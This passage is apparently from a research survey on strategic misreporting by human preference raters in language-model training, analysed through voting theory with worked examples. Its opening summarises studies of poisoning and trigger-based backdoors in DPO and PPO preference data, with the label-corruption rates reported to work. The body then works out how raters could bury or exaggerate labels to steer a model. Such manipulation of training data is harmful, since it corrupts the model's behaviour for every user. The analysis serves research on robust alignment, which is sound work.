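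Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on three families of language models, including Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. They report that corrupting 0.5% of the data could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. They also report that backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a chosen trigger, need at least 4% against methods based on PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the language model using scores from a separate reward model. This suggests that DPO is easier to manipulate. Nika and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for distant targets, but their theory doesn't model hidden triggers, so the two results don't directly conflict. *PoisonBench* (2024) extended similar tests to several alternatives to DPO, using corrupted HH data.

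In later work, Yang and colleagues compared deliberately chosen flips with an equal number of random ones, which separates the effect of choosing which pairs to flip from the effect of the number of false labels. Hillel and colleagues tested attackers who had no access to the dataset and found that some attacks still worked.

### What a rater with assigned pairs could do

Apart from Hillel's simulated user, the attackers in these experiments could usually search a large dataset for the best labels to change, whereas an ordinary rater labels whichever pairs arrive. Random flips don't model that rater either, because a rater can choose which response each false label favours.

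Suppose 65% of honest labels agree with the reward model trained on them, and someone who controls 5% of the labels wants to weaken the model's preferences.

| Who changes the labels | Labels that stop agreeing | Labels that start agreeing | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (random flips) | 3.25% | 1.75% | 1.5 points |
| A rater with a random 5% of pairs | 3.25% | none | 3.25 points |
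| An experimenter who can pick any 5% | 5% | none | 5 points |

The rater flips only those of their labels that agree with the model. These flips do about twice as much damage as random flips and about two thirds as much as the experimenter's. The experimenter's advantage grows if they also pick high-leverage pairs, which a rater who is assigned pairs at random cannot do.

By this reasoning, an ordinary rater could achieve less than the targeted results above, but more than the random ones, with the same number of false labels. A more direct test would give a simulated rater a utility function and a random few percent of the pairs, then compare training on the rater's honest labels with training on its best misreport. None of these studies did this or tested exaggeration or burying in a trained language model.

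## What the rater must know, and how misreporting backfires

How much a rater needs to know about the other labels depends on the kind of misreport.

With two responses, a rater who prefers A can safely exaggerate that preference without knowing anything about the other raters. Choosing A more often raises A's pooled win rate whatever the other labels are, and a higher win rate either raises the probability that the trained policy gives A or leaves it unchanged. This holds for every KL strength and every reference policy.

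This guarantee no longer holds when there is a third response. Suppose a rater values A at 5, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and supplies 5% of the comparisons for each pair. In the stochastic version, an honest rater chooses A almost every time it appears and chooses B over C 52.5% of the time. If the rater instead always chooses the response they prefer, A gains almost nothing, because it already won nearly all of their comparisons, but B gains many extra wins over C. B's summed win rate rises by 0.023 relative to A's. If A was ahead by less than that, B now ranks first, and the rater gets a response they value 4.9 less. They would have done better to exaggerate only in comparisons that include A.

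### A lie that elects the worst response

Burying worked in the medical example because the refusal was too far behind to win. Now suppose the third response, C, could win. The rater again ranks A above B above C, supplies 5% of the comparisons for each pair, and labels deterministically. Of the other raters' comparisons, 42% favour A over B, 50% favour A over C, and 48% favour B over C.

| Summed win rate | A | B | C | Top response |
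|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.974 | 1.057 | 0.969 | B |
| Voting for C over B | 0.974 | 1.007 | 1.019 | C |

The lie replaces the rater's second choice with their last. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the rater loses 1 under a top-response policy. With a uniform reference policy, they lose about 0.63 at β = 0.02 and 0.02 at β = 1.

Reversing the labels on B and C could not have made A win here. With honest labels, B leads A by 0.083, and reversing every label on B and C reduces that lead by only 0.05. It reduces B's lead over C by 0.10, because each reversed label takes a win from B and gives it to C. B stays first until the rater has reversed 88% of these labels, at which point C overtakes it.

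Honest training ranks B first here, as it does in the medical example. With three responses, burying B makes A overtake it if B's honest lead over A is less than s, but A wins only if C also trails A by more than s. If C trails A by less than s and B by less than 2s, C wins instead. The rater therefore needs to know which response is the main rival, how close the third one is, and what share of the comparisons they supply. They can learn only the first of these from the deployed model's answers.

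### The expected gain under uncertainty

A rater who doesn't know the totals has to weigh the possible results. With a top-response policy, the expected gain from burying B is

P(A replaces B)·(u(A) − u(B)) − P(C replaces B)·(u(B) − u(C)) − P(C replaces A)·(u(A) − u(C)).

The last term covers races that A would have won honestly, where the extra votes for C let it pass A.

Suppose s = 0.05, the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and A's honest total is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 below B's to 0.2 above it. If the rater knows that C is far behind, burying B changes the winner from B to A with probability 0.05/0.4, so the expected gain is 0.125. If C's total is just as uncertain as A's, and independent of it, burying B changes the winner from B to A 3.9% of the time, from B to C 11.7% of the time and from A to C 6.3% of the time, so the expected gain is −0.20. A rater who could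 see all three totals first, and buried B only when that would change the winner from B to A, would gain 0.039 on average.

Whether misreporting pays off depends on the rater's utilities as well as the probabilities. If the rater values B at 1.8 instead of 1, replacing B with A gains only 0.2, while replacing B with C loses 1.8. To pay off, misreporting would then have to be at least nine times as likely to replace B with A as with C, even if there were no risk to A.

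A rater who considers B and C equally strong should never bury B. Under such beliefs, swapping B and C in the rater's labels swaps their chances of winning and leaves A's chance unchanged, so the lie only moves probability from the rater's second choice to the last. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) reports a result consistent with this. Majumdar and Sen (2004) showed that, under a large class of voting rules, a voter who considers all preferences of the other voters equally likely has no reason to lie. They also showed that no reasonable deterministic rule keeps this property across a large set of other beliefs.

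*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) defines a rule as strategyproof with respect to a set of beliefs if no voter whose belief is in the set expects to gain by lying. For pooled rewards, the question is therefore whether raters have good reason to think that one particular response is the main rival. For many prompts they probably do, since a refusal to answer an ordinary question is rarely a contender.

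### Which results on partial information carry over

*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) defines a dominating manipulation as a false vote that, given what the voter knows, never gives the voter a worse outcome than a truthful vote and sometimes gives a better one. The paper proves that Borda count allows no dominating manipulation when the voter knows nothing about the other votes.

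This result also holds for pooled rewards with a top-response policy, equally frequent pairs and deterministic labels, provided the rater's share is too small to decide the outcome alone. In the case of burying, the others' labels might put B and C almost level and A far behind, and the false label would then make C win. A rater with no information can't rule this out. The protection is limited, though, because the result shows only that every lie carries some risk, and a rater who thinks the risk is small may still expect to gain.

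Even a little information can make some lies safe. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, prove that Borda count allows a safe lie when a poll announces only who would win if everyone voted honestly. Their proof uses a lie other than burying. Suppose the poll announces C, the rater's last choice, as the winner. The rater can falsely vote for B over A, which raises B, lowers A and leaves C's total unchanged. Either C still wins or B does, and the rater loses nothing because A was not winning.

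Conitzer and colleagues seem to say the opposite, that most voting rules remain immune when the manipulator knows only the current winner, but their poll counts different votes. It covers only the other voters, so the manipulator's honest vote might still elect their favourite, and lying could lose that chance. Reijngoud and Endriss also count the manipulator's honest vote, which fits a rater who labelled honestly in one round of training, looks at the resulting model and expects the next round to use similar comparisons.

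*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) discusses a related incentive for companies that rank their own models for a leaderboard. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly worse open-weight one, and knows that neither can top the overall leaderboard. It may then do better by ranking the open-weight model higher, to improve that model's position on a separate leaderboard for open models. As with the vote for B over A, the company gives up little by lying because it knows that its better option can't win.

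Missing information can also make a good lie harder to compute. With full information, a single Borda voter can find one easily by ranking the favourite first and the others in reverse order of their current totals. Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding a dominating manipulation becomes NP-hard if as few as four pairs are unknown in each of the other votes. NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) likewise finds that several rules that are easy to manipulate with full information become intractable to manipulate when a few pairs are missing. The difficulty also depends on what counts as success. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) distinguishes votes that elect the favourite in at least one possible completion of the missing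 information from votes that do so in all of them.

These hardness results offer little protection to a reward model. The proof for Borda uses a number of candidates that grows with the size of the problem, while a rater comparing three responses has only six rankings to consider. The proof also relies on each of the other votes being a consistent ranking. Pooled data usually contain separate comparisons from many people, so the unknown labels don't constrain each other in this way. The rater is limited by missing information, which computation can't replace.

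### How well voters do with limited information

The theorems about safe lies don't measure how much a voter gains on average. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to choose which ranking one voter should submit. The simulated elections had three to six candidates and 5 to 21 voters, so each voter cast about 5% to 20% of the votes. A few real raters, such as the busiest WebGPT contractors, have shares in this range.

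Under Borda count, networks could gain on average from misreporting when they knew only which candidate would win each two-way majority contest. Knowing the margins increased the gain, especially with six candidates, and knowing only the order of the margins by size helped about as much. Knowing the number of first-place votes for each candidate was nearly useless with six candidates. A rater could estimate the margins from published comparisons if the raters who made them resembled those in the training data.

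Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, gave a group of ten manipulators a probability distribution over the other votes and computed the group's best strategy. In one Borda experiment with six candidates and moderately similar voters, the group tried to elect the candidate who came second in the typical ranking. It succeeded 68% of the time against 100 honest voters and 5% of the time against 600, as its share of the votes fell from 9% to under 2%. These figures overstate the gain from lying, because they include cases in which the candidate needed the group's votes but would have won even if those votes had been honest.

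Lu and colleagues also tested the method on ballots from an Irish election with nine candidates. They based the manipulators' beliefs on a model fitted to 3,000 of the ballots, and that model predicted the manipulators' chances of success reasonably well. A rater would therefore need to see only a representative sample of the dataset.

Lu and colleagues prove that when a group knows nothing and cares only about electing its favourite of three candidates, its best strategy is to split its last-place votes about evenly between the two rivals. One rater with many comparisons of the rivals, B and C, could hedge in the same way by choosing each about half the time. But for a rater who also prefers B to C, this split has a drawback, since it lowers B's chances and raises C's.

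People are more cautious than these calculations imply they should be. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran three-person Borda elections with four alternatives and real payments. One voter in each group learned the other two voters' preferences. If everyone voted honestly, this voter's second choice won and paid the voter 9 units. The voter could elect their favourite instead, worth 14 units, by ranking the second choice last, as long as the other two voted honestly.

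Only 11% to 17% of the informed voters did this. When they could also see the other two votes before choosing, about half of those who could gain by lying did so. The caution was reasonable because the lie left the favourite with 9 points against 8 for each of the next two. One unexpected vote could then elect the third choice, worth 3. A voter had 5 to gain and at least 6 to lose, so lying would raise the expected payoff only if more than 55% of the changes it caused were improvements. Nearly half of the voters who didn't know the actual votes lied in the safer direction, by ranking their second choice above their favourite.

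### A false vote on one prompt changes the answers to others

When the reward depends on features that prompts share, a false label also changes the learned rewards of answers the rater never saw. The Borda result then no longer holds in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each response's reward can vary independently.

The medical example shows the effect if the reward has two features, one for answering the question and one for heavy caveats. The direct answer A has only the first feature, the hedged answer B has both, and the refusal C has neither. A rater who values answering at 2 and caveats at −1 then has the same utilities as before, 2, 1 and 0. The fitted rewards are also the same, and in terms of features they are:

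| Weight on | Honest | Burying B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 1.416 | 1.299 |
| Heavy caveats | 0.069 | −0.007 |

A false vote for C over B counts against everything that B has and C lacks. It lowers the weight on caveats, as the rater intended, but also the weight on answering, the trait the rater values most.

The next table gives the rater's gain per prompt when the developer uses these weights on other prompts, with a uniform reference policy. On both ordinary and sensitive questions, the model chooses between a direct answer and a refusal, but on sensitive questions other training data have lowered the reward of any answer by 1.35.

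| β | Medical question | Ordinary question | Sensitive question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.006 | −0.038 | −0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | −0.027 | −0.117 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.57 |
| Top response | 1 | 0 | −2 |

At β = 0.5, a rater who lies loses more on each ordinary question than they gain on each medical one. Under a top-response policy, the lie doesn't change the response to ordinary questions, because answering scores far higher than refusing. But it does turn the answer to a sensitive question into a refusal, so the rater loses overall if users ask more than one sensitive question for every two medical ones.

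Spillover can also help the rater, because the lower weight on caveats favours the direct answer on any prompt where it competes with a hedged one. Both effects are smaller if honest comparisons on many other topics also involve these features.

A false report can weaken the rater's influence even when no prompt is close. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses pooled training when the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' weights, in which each rater counts for less as their preferences become more decisive. This limits how far any one rater can pull the result.

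Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and a rater who labels deterministically cares only about the first. If they label as though their weights were (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), they lower the second feature's learned weight but lose 29% of their influence on the first feature's weight. Each label in a pooled model has to express both preferences, so on some pairs the rater must choose the option with less of the feature they care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same false report with separate utility estimates, where the rater's declared weight on the first feature stays at full strength.

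## What happens when many raters misreport at once

The calculations so far change one rater's labels and hold everyone else's fixed. But if one rater can gain by misreporting, others probably can too, and their misreports can change which report is best for the first rater. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which no rater could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and real raters may never reach it.

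### When everyone exaggerates

With two responses, A and B, exaggerating benefits a rater whatever the others report, so it is a dominant strategy, and in equilibrium all raters exaggerate. A's pooled win rate then equals the share of comparisons that come from raters who prefer A.

Suppose 60% of the comparisons come from raters who value A above B by 0.5, and 40% from raters who value B above A by 3. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy chooses A at the same rate that A wins in the pooled data.

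| | Truthful (stochastic) | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer A choose it | 62% | 100% |
| Raters who prefer B choose A | 5% | 0% |
| Probability of A | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Average utility, compared with a coin toss | +0.10 | −0.09 |

When many raters misreport at once, average utility falls by about 0.19, leaving it lower than if a coin toss chose the response. The raters who prefer A only mildly have many votes against their own preference to withhold, while the others have almost none. Each rater who prefers A gains 0.10, and each rater who prefers B loses 0.62. Under a top-response policy, the winner changes from B to A, and average utility falls by 0.9.

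Truthful stochastic labels roughly reflect how much raters care. A rater with a utility difference of 3 picks their favourite 95% of the time, a margin of 91 percentage points over the other response. At a difference of 0.5, the margin is only 24 points. The raters who prefer B, who have the larger difference, therefore have 3.7 times as much influence per comparison, though they have six times as much at stake. If every rater exaggerates by always picking their favourite, all comparisons count equally. The fitted reward difference is then log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 however strong the preferences are, and no later analysis of the pooled labels can recover their strength.

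A developer could get the same policy by picking a rater at random for each answer, in proportion to the raters' shares, and giving that rater's favourite answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a lottery achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average utility. In their proof, one rater strongly wants more of some feature and the others want less of it, by amounts that cancel out on average. All of them also slightly want a second feature. The best policy would give them that second feature, but each rater's ideal model puts nearly all its weight on the disputed one, so a lottery between those models provides almost none of what they all want.

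The experiments suggest that real disagreements are less extreme. People differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences in the data on kidney allocation and food donations, but they also differed in direction in the trolley problems and chatbot comparisons. Making the simulated raters more deterministic, which has the same effect as all of them exaggerating, made the benefits of pooled training more unequal. In the chatbot data, it left some people worse off than coin tosses would have.

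Exaggeration can also help everyone, because it removes noise. If all raters prefer A by 0.5, truthful labels produce a policy that gives A only 62% of the time, while exaggerated labels raise this to 100%. In general, exaggeration lowers average utility when the side with more at stake in total has fewer votes against its own preference to withhold.

When comparisons cover several topics, misreporting can leave every group worse off. Suppose lawyers and doctors each supply half of the comparisons. On legal questions, the lawyers prefer one style by 3 and the doctors prefer the opposite style by 0.5. On medical questions, the strengths are reversed. The group that cares more gets its preferred style 67% of the time if both groups label truthfully, but only 50% of the time if both exaggerate. Over one legal and one medical question, exaggerating raises a group's own payoff by 0.17 and lowers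 the other's by 0.58. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because exaggerating is each group's dominant strategy, but each loses 0.41 when both do it.

### Two raters who bury each other's favourite

With three responses and a top-response policy, a rater's best report can depend on what the others do. Suppose Ann and Ben each supply 49% of the comparisons for every pair. Ann ranks A above B above C, and Ben ranks B above A above C. The other 2% come from raters who honestly rank C above A above B. All raters label deterministically. Ann and Ben can each report honestly or bury the other's favourite below C. Each cell gives the winner, followed by the summed win rates of A, B and C.

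| | Ben is honest | Ben buries A |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | A wins (1.49, 1.47, 0.04) | B wins (1.00, 1.47, 0.53) |
| Ann buries B | A wins (1.49, 0.98, 0.53) | C wins (1.00, 0.98, 1.02) |

Suppose each rater values their own favourite at 2, the other's favourite at 1 and C at 0. Honest reporting by both is not an equilibrium, because Ben can bury A and get B. Burying by both is not an equilibrium either, because C then wins, and either rater could get 1 instead of 0 by reporting honestly.

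Both outcomes with a single liar are equilibria. If Ben buries A, Ann has to accept B, because burying B in return would elect C. Likewise, Ben has to accept A if Ann buries B. Economists call this kind of game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

C can win with almost no real support. If a share h of the labels comes from raters who honestly rank C first, mutual burying gives A a total of 1, B a total of 1 − h and C a total of 1 + h, so C wins whenever h is above zero.

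Ann's position differs from Ben's because A narrowly wins an honest vote. Burying B gains her nothing if Ben is honest and hurts her if he isn't, so its only use is to deter him. That works if Ben sees her labels before he chooses. If they choose at the same time and lying carries even a tiny penalty, burying B is no longer a best response for Ann. The only equilibrium left is the one in which she is honest, Ben lies, and B wins, so a small penalty for lying doesn't guarantee the honest result.

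Ben can also overtake an honest Ann by reversing just over 4% of his labels on A and C. Ann can then retake the lead by reversing a few of hers, and the two can keep responding to each other by reversing more labels until nearly all the relevant labels are false.

A KL-regularized policy changes the game. The next table gives Ann's utility and then Ben's, with a uniform reference policy.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | Top response |
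|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.49, 1.48 | 1.52, 1.48 | 2, 1 |
| Only Ann buries | 1.45, 1.13 | 1.74, 1.13 | 2, 1 |
| Only Ben buries | 1.14, 1.43 | 1.14, 1.72 | 1, 2 |
| Both bury | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0, 0 |

At β = 1, both raters do better with honest labels than with full burying, whatever the other does, although reversing a few labels would still bring a tiny gain. At β = 0.5, the game is chicken again, and Ann now has a real reason to lie, because burying B raises her chance of getting A from about half to 79%. A tiny penalty for lying therefore no longer rules out the equilibrium in which she lies.

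There is also an equilibrium at β = 0.5 in which both randomize. Each buries slightly under 60% of the time, so both bury in about a third of cases. Their expected utilities are 1.30 and 1.27, well below what they would get if both were honest.

### Many small raters

With many small raters and a top-response policy, almost any set of reports is a Nash equilibrium. A rater with share s can change the difference between two responses' summed win rates by at most 2(m − 1)s, where m is the number of responses. With three responses and a share of 0.1%, that is 0.004. If the winner leads by more than this, no single rater can change the result, so none can gain by changing their report. Suppose 1,000 equal raters all prefer A to B to C but all report the reverse. C wins by far more than 0.004, so these reports are a Nash equilibrium.

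Theorists use refinements to discard such equilibria. One excludes reports that can never help the rater, such as voting against one's favourite when there are only two responses. Another assumes that raters slightly prefer honesty, so a rater who can't affect the result reports honestly. Everyone reporting honestly is then an equilibrium whenever the honest winner's lead is too large for one rater to overturn.

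A finite β is a more natural refinement, because every label then changes the policy slightly and few raters are exactly indifferent. Suppose two large groups of small raters replace Ann and Ben, one with Ann's preferences and one with Ben's. Suppose also that the 2% who rank C first split evenly between A and B as their second choice. A and B are then symmetric, so there is an equilibrium in which both groups bury equally often.

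Under the earlier rule for the balanced case, a rater should vote for the response with the higher score π(u − U). If C has probability c, and A and B share the rest equally, the average utility U is 1.5(1 − c) for both groups. In Ann's group, B's score is (1 − c)(1 − U)/2 and C's is −cU, and these are equal when c = 1/9. Below that, C scores higher, so raters in her group gain by burying B under C. Each false label makes C more common, and the gain disappears when C reaches a ninth of the answers.

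Since the fitted rewards differ widely here, the table uses the full Hessian.

| β | Rival-against-C labels that are false | Probability of C, honest | Probability of C, equilibrium | Each rater's utility, honest | Each rater's utility, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.02% | 10.1% | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 91% | near 0% | 11.1% | 1.50 | 1.33 |

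At β = 0.1, users get C in one answer out of nine, although 98% of the labels come from raters who like it least. Both groups would be better off if everyone reported honestly. Lowering β further makes the raters bury more but leaves C's probability at about a ninth. There may also be equilibria in which one group buries more than the other.

A small disincentive to lie could prevent this outcome. If everyone else is honest, a rater with share s gains about 0.48s/β by burying, which is about 0.005 for a share of 0.1% and β = 0.1. If the extra effort, a bad conscience or the risk of dismissal outweighs this gain for each rater, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest.

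### Do the gains vanish as raters multiply?

In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2019) call a procedure strategyproof in the large if truthful reporting becomes optimal as the number of participants grows without limit, whenever the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every type of report some probability. An auction in which all winners pay the same price meets this definition, but one in which winners pay their own bids does not, because even a bidder too small to influence anyone else does better by bidding less than the goods are worth to them.

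Azevedo and Budish prove that if a procedure treats participants alike and no participant ever prefers another's outcome to their own, the largest expected gain from misreporting shrinks at nearly the rate of 1/√n or faster, where n is the number of participants. Pooled training meets both conditions when all raters have equal shares, because it treats them alike and gives them all the same policy. Each rater's expected gain from misreporting therefore approaches zero as the number of raters grows.

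The case of two responses shows where the square root comes from. Under a top-response policy, a single vote matters only if the others are tied. If 100 other raters each vote once and choose response A with probability 0.5, they tie 8% of the time. With 10,000 others, they tie 0.8% of the time. If the probability of choosing A is 0.45 instead, 100 raters tie 4.8% of the time and 10,000 practically never do.

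This result is less reassuring for reward learning than for auctions. A bidder who can't affect prices still affects what they buy, so they have a reason to be truthful. But a rater who can't affect the policy has no reason to prefer a true report to a false one. By the same reasoning, any voting rule that treats voters alike, including Borda count, passes the test, so a developer can't use the test to find out which way of pooling labels is harder to manipulate.

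Misreporting can also have a large collective effect even when each rater gains little from it. In the example with 60% and 40%, exaggeration moves the probability of A from 0.39 to 0.60 whether there are ten raters or ten million, although each rater's own gain shrinks in proportion to their share.

The limit also assumes that each rater's share of the relevant comparisons goes to zero. If a developer hires more raters to cover more prompts, and each pair still gets one label, the number of raters per question may not grow. The assumption of independent reports fails if a labeling company or an online campaign tells many raters what to choose.

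Azevedo and Budish also describe how to spare participants from strategizing. If a procedure has equilibria that change smoothly with the mix of preferences, its operator can ask participants for their real preferences and play the equilibrium strategies for them. With two responses, the developer would simply ask each rater which one they prefer and record that answer for all of the rater's comparisons. Raters would no longer need to exaggerate, but the recorded answers would still not show how strong their preferences are. Ann and Ben's game has no such simple fix, because the developer would have to choose between its two equilibria.

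### What theorists have solved

No published work appears to find the equilibrium of the Bradley–Terry game, in which several raters care about a policy trained on their pooled comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest. Their result on overstating resolves the case where the deployed model chooses between pairs, although strictly that version has no equilibrium, because no report is best. Kleine Buening and colleagues study whether raters can gain by lying but don't look for equilibria. An and Du describe label collection as a mechanism-design problem in which the platform must choose its incentives, sampling and aggregation rule together, but they don't solve the game either.

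The nearest complete solution is for an averaging rule. In *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, Renault and Trannoy (2005) study voters who each name a number between 0 and 1, with the weighted average as the result. Each voter has an ideal result and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. In equilibrium, voters who want a result higher than the equilibrium one vote 1, and those who want a lower one vote 0. Renault and Trannoy prove that an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria give the same result, which is the median of the voters' ideals and the cumulative weights taken together. The cumulative weights are the running totals of the voters' weights, added in order from the highest ideal to the lowest, without the final total of 1.

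This theorem covers the Bradley–Terry game with two responses. At β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, the probability of A is the weighted average of the raters' choice rates. The raters in this section want that probability to be 0 or 1, but others might want something in between. Suppose four equally weighted raters want a chatbot to joke in 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% of its answers. If each votes for the joking response at their ideal rate, the chatbot jokes 15% of the time. In equilibrium, the rater who wants 30% always votes for jokes and the others never do, so the chatbot jokes 25% of the time. For other values of β, one can apply the theorem after converting each ideal probability into the pooled win rate that would produce it.

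*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that, as the number of voters grows, the equilibrium result approaches the point y for which the weighted share of voters with ideals above y equals y. If the average ideal is 0.5, this result lies between about 0.29 and 0.71, so strategic voting can move it by at most 0.21, a much tighter limit than any known for burying. The paper also reports that French firms, which may divide a training tax among several schools, typically give it all to one, as the theory predicts. But it cites a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori that found only moderate misreporting, with results between the honest and the strategic ones.

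*The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) extends the analysis to models with many parameters. Each participant supplies one data point, may falsify its value within a fixed range, and wants the fitted model's prediction at that point to be close to the true value. For a broad class of regression methods, Hossain and Shah prove that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium gives the same fitted model. They also prove that a strategyproof method could produce that model from honest data. As in the averaging game, each participant either gets the prediction they want or reports an extreme value.

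Their results also show that a game with few permitted reports can have equilibria that disappear when the players get more options. Suppose one person wants an average to be 0.4 and another wants it to be 0.5. If they can report any number from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is for them to report 0 and 1. If they can report only 0, 1 or their true value, honesty is also an equilibrium, because neither can adjust their report slightly. Ann and Ben's game also permits few reports, but both of its equilibria survive when they get more options. If Ben buries fully, Ann can get at best a three-way tie by reversing only some of her labels, and she values that no more than B if a lottery breaks the tie. If Ann buries fully, Ben can't make B win.

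Hossain and Shah measure the harm by the price of anarchy, the squared error in equilibrium divided by the smallest possible squared error. They prove that this ratio has no upper limit for many of these methods, but it can exaggerate the damage. In one of their examples, applied to 100 people whose reports are averaged, 99 people want a result of 1 and one wants 0.99. The 99 report 1 and the other person reports 0, so the result is 0.99. The squared error is then 100 times the minimum, even though the result is within 0.01 of what everyone wants.

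Their theorems don't cover the Bradley–Terry loss, but the uniqueness argument carries over to a similar game. Suppose each rater i labels their own pair nᵢ times, chooses one response at rate μᵢ, and has an ideal value for the fitted reward difference aᵢ on that pair. A reward penalty keeps the fit finite and unique. If two equilibria, 1 and 2, led to different fits, then comparing the two minimized losses would give

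sum over raters of nᵢ(μᵢ¹ − μᵢ²)(aᵢ¹ − aᵢ²) > 0.

But in equilibrium, a rater whose aᵢ is too low votes at rate 1, and one whose aᵢ is too high votes at rate 0. So if aᵢ is higher in equilibrium 1 than in equilibrium 2, μᵢ can't also be higher. No term in the sum can be positive, so the two fits must be the same.

The argument depends on each rater caring only about their own pair. Ann and Ben care about which response wins overall, and they can affect the winner by lying about pairs that don't include their favourite. Their game has two equilibria with different winners, so pooled training with a top-response policy does not always have a unique equilibrium.

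In *Round-Robin Political Tournaments* (Pongou and Tchantcho, 2021), whether truthful voting is an equilibrium also depends on what voters care about. Voters decide every pair of candidates in a separate contest, and their dissatisfaction adds up over all the pairs. Truthful voting is then an equilibrium if and only if a voter who is indifferent between two candidates doesn't mind whether the contest ranks one above the other or leaves them tied. This result doesn't carry over directly to Bradley–Terry training, which doesn't decide pairs separately.

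Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the pooled fit with a median. They estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. A rater whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating that weight. If the available policies can set each feature independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. Average utility also approaches its maximum as the number of raters grows, provided that the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters. Few preference datasets come close to meeting this condition. Community Alignment, for example, has thousands of raters but a median of only 67 comparisons each.
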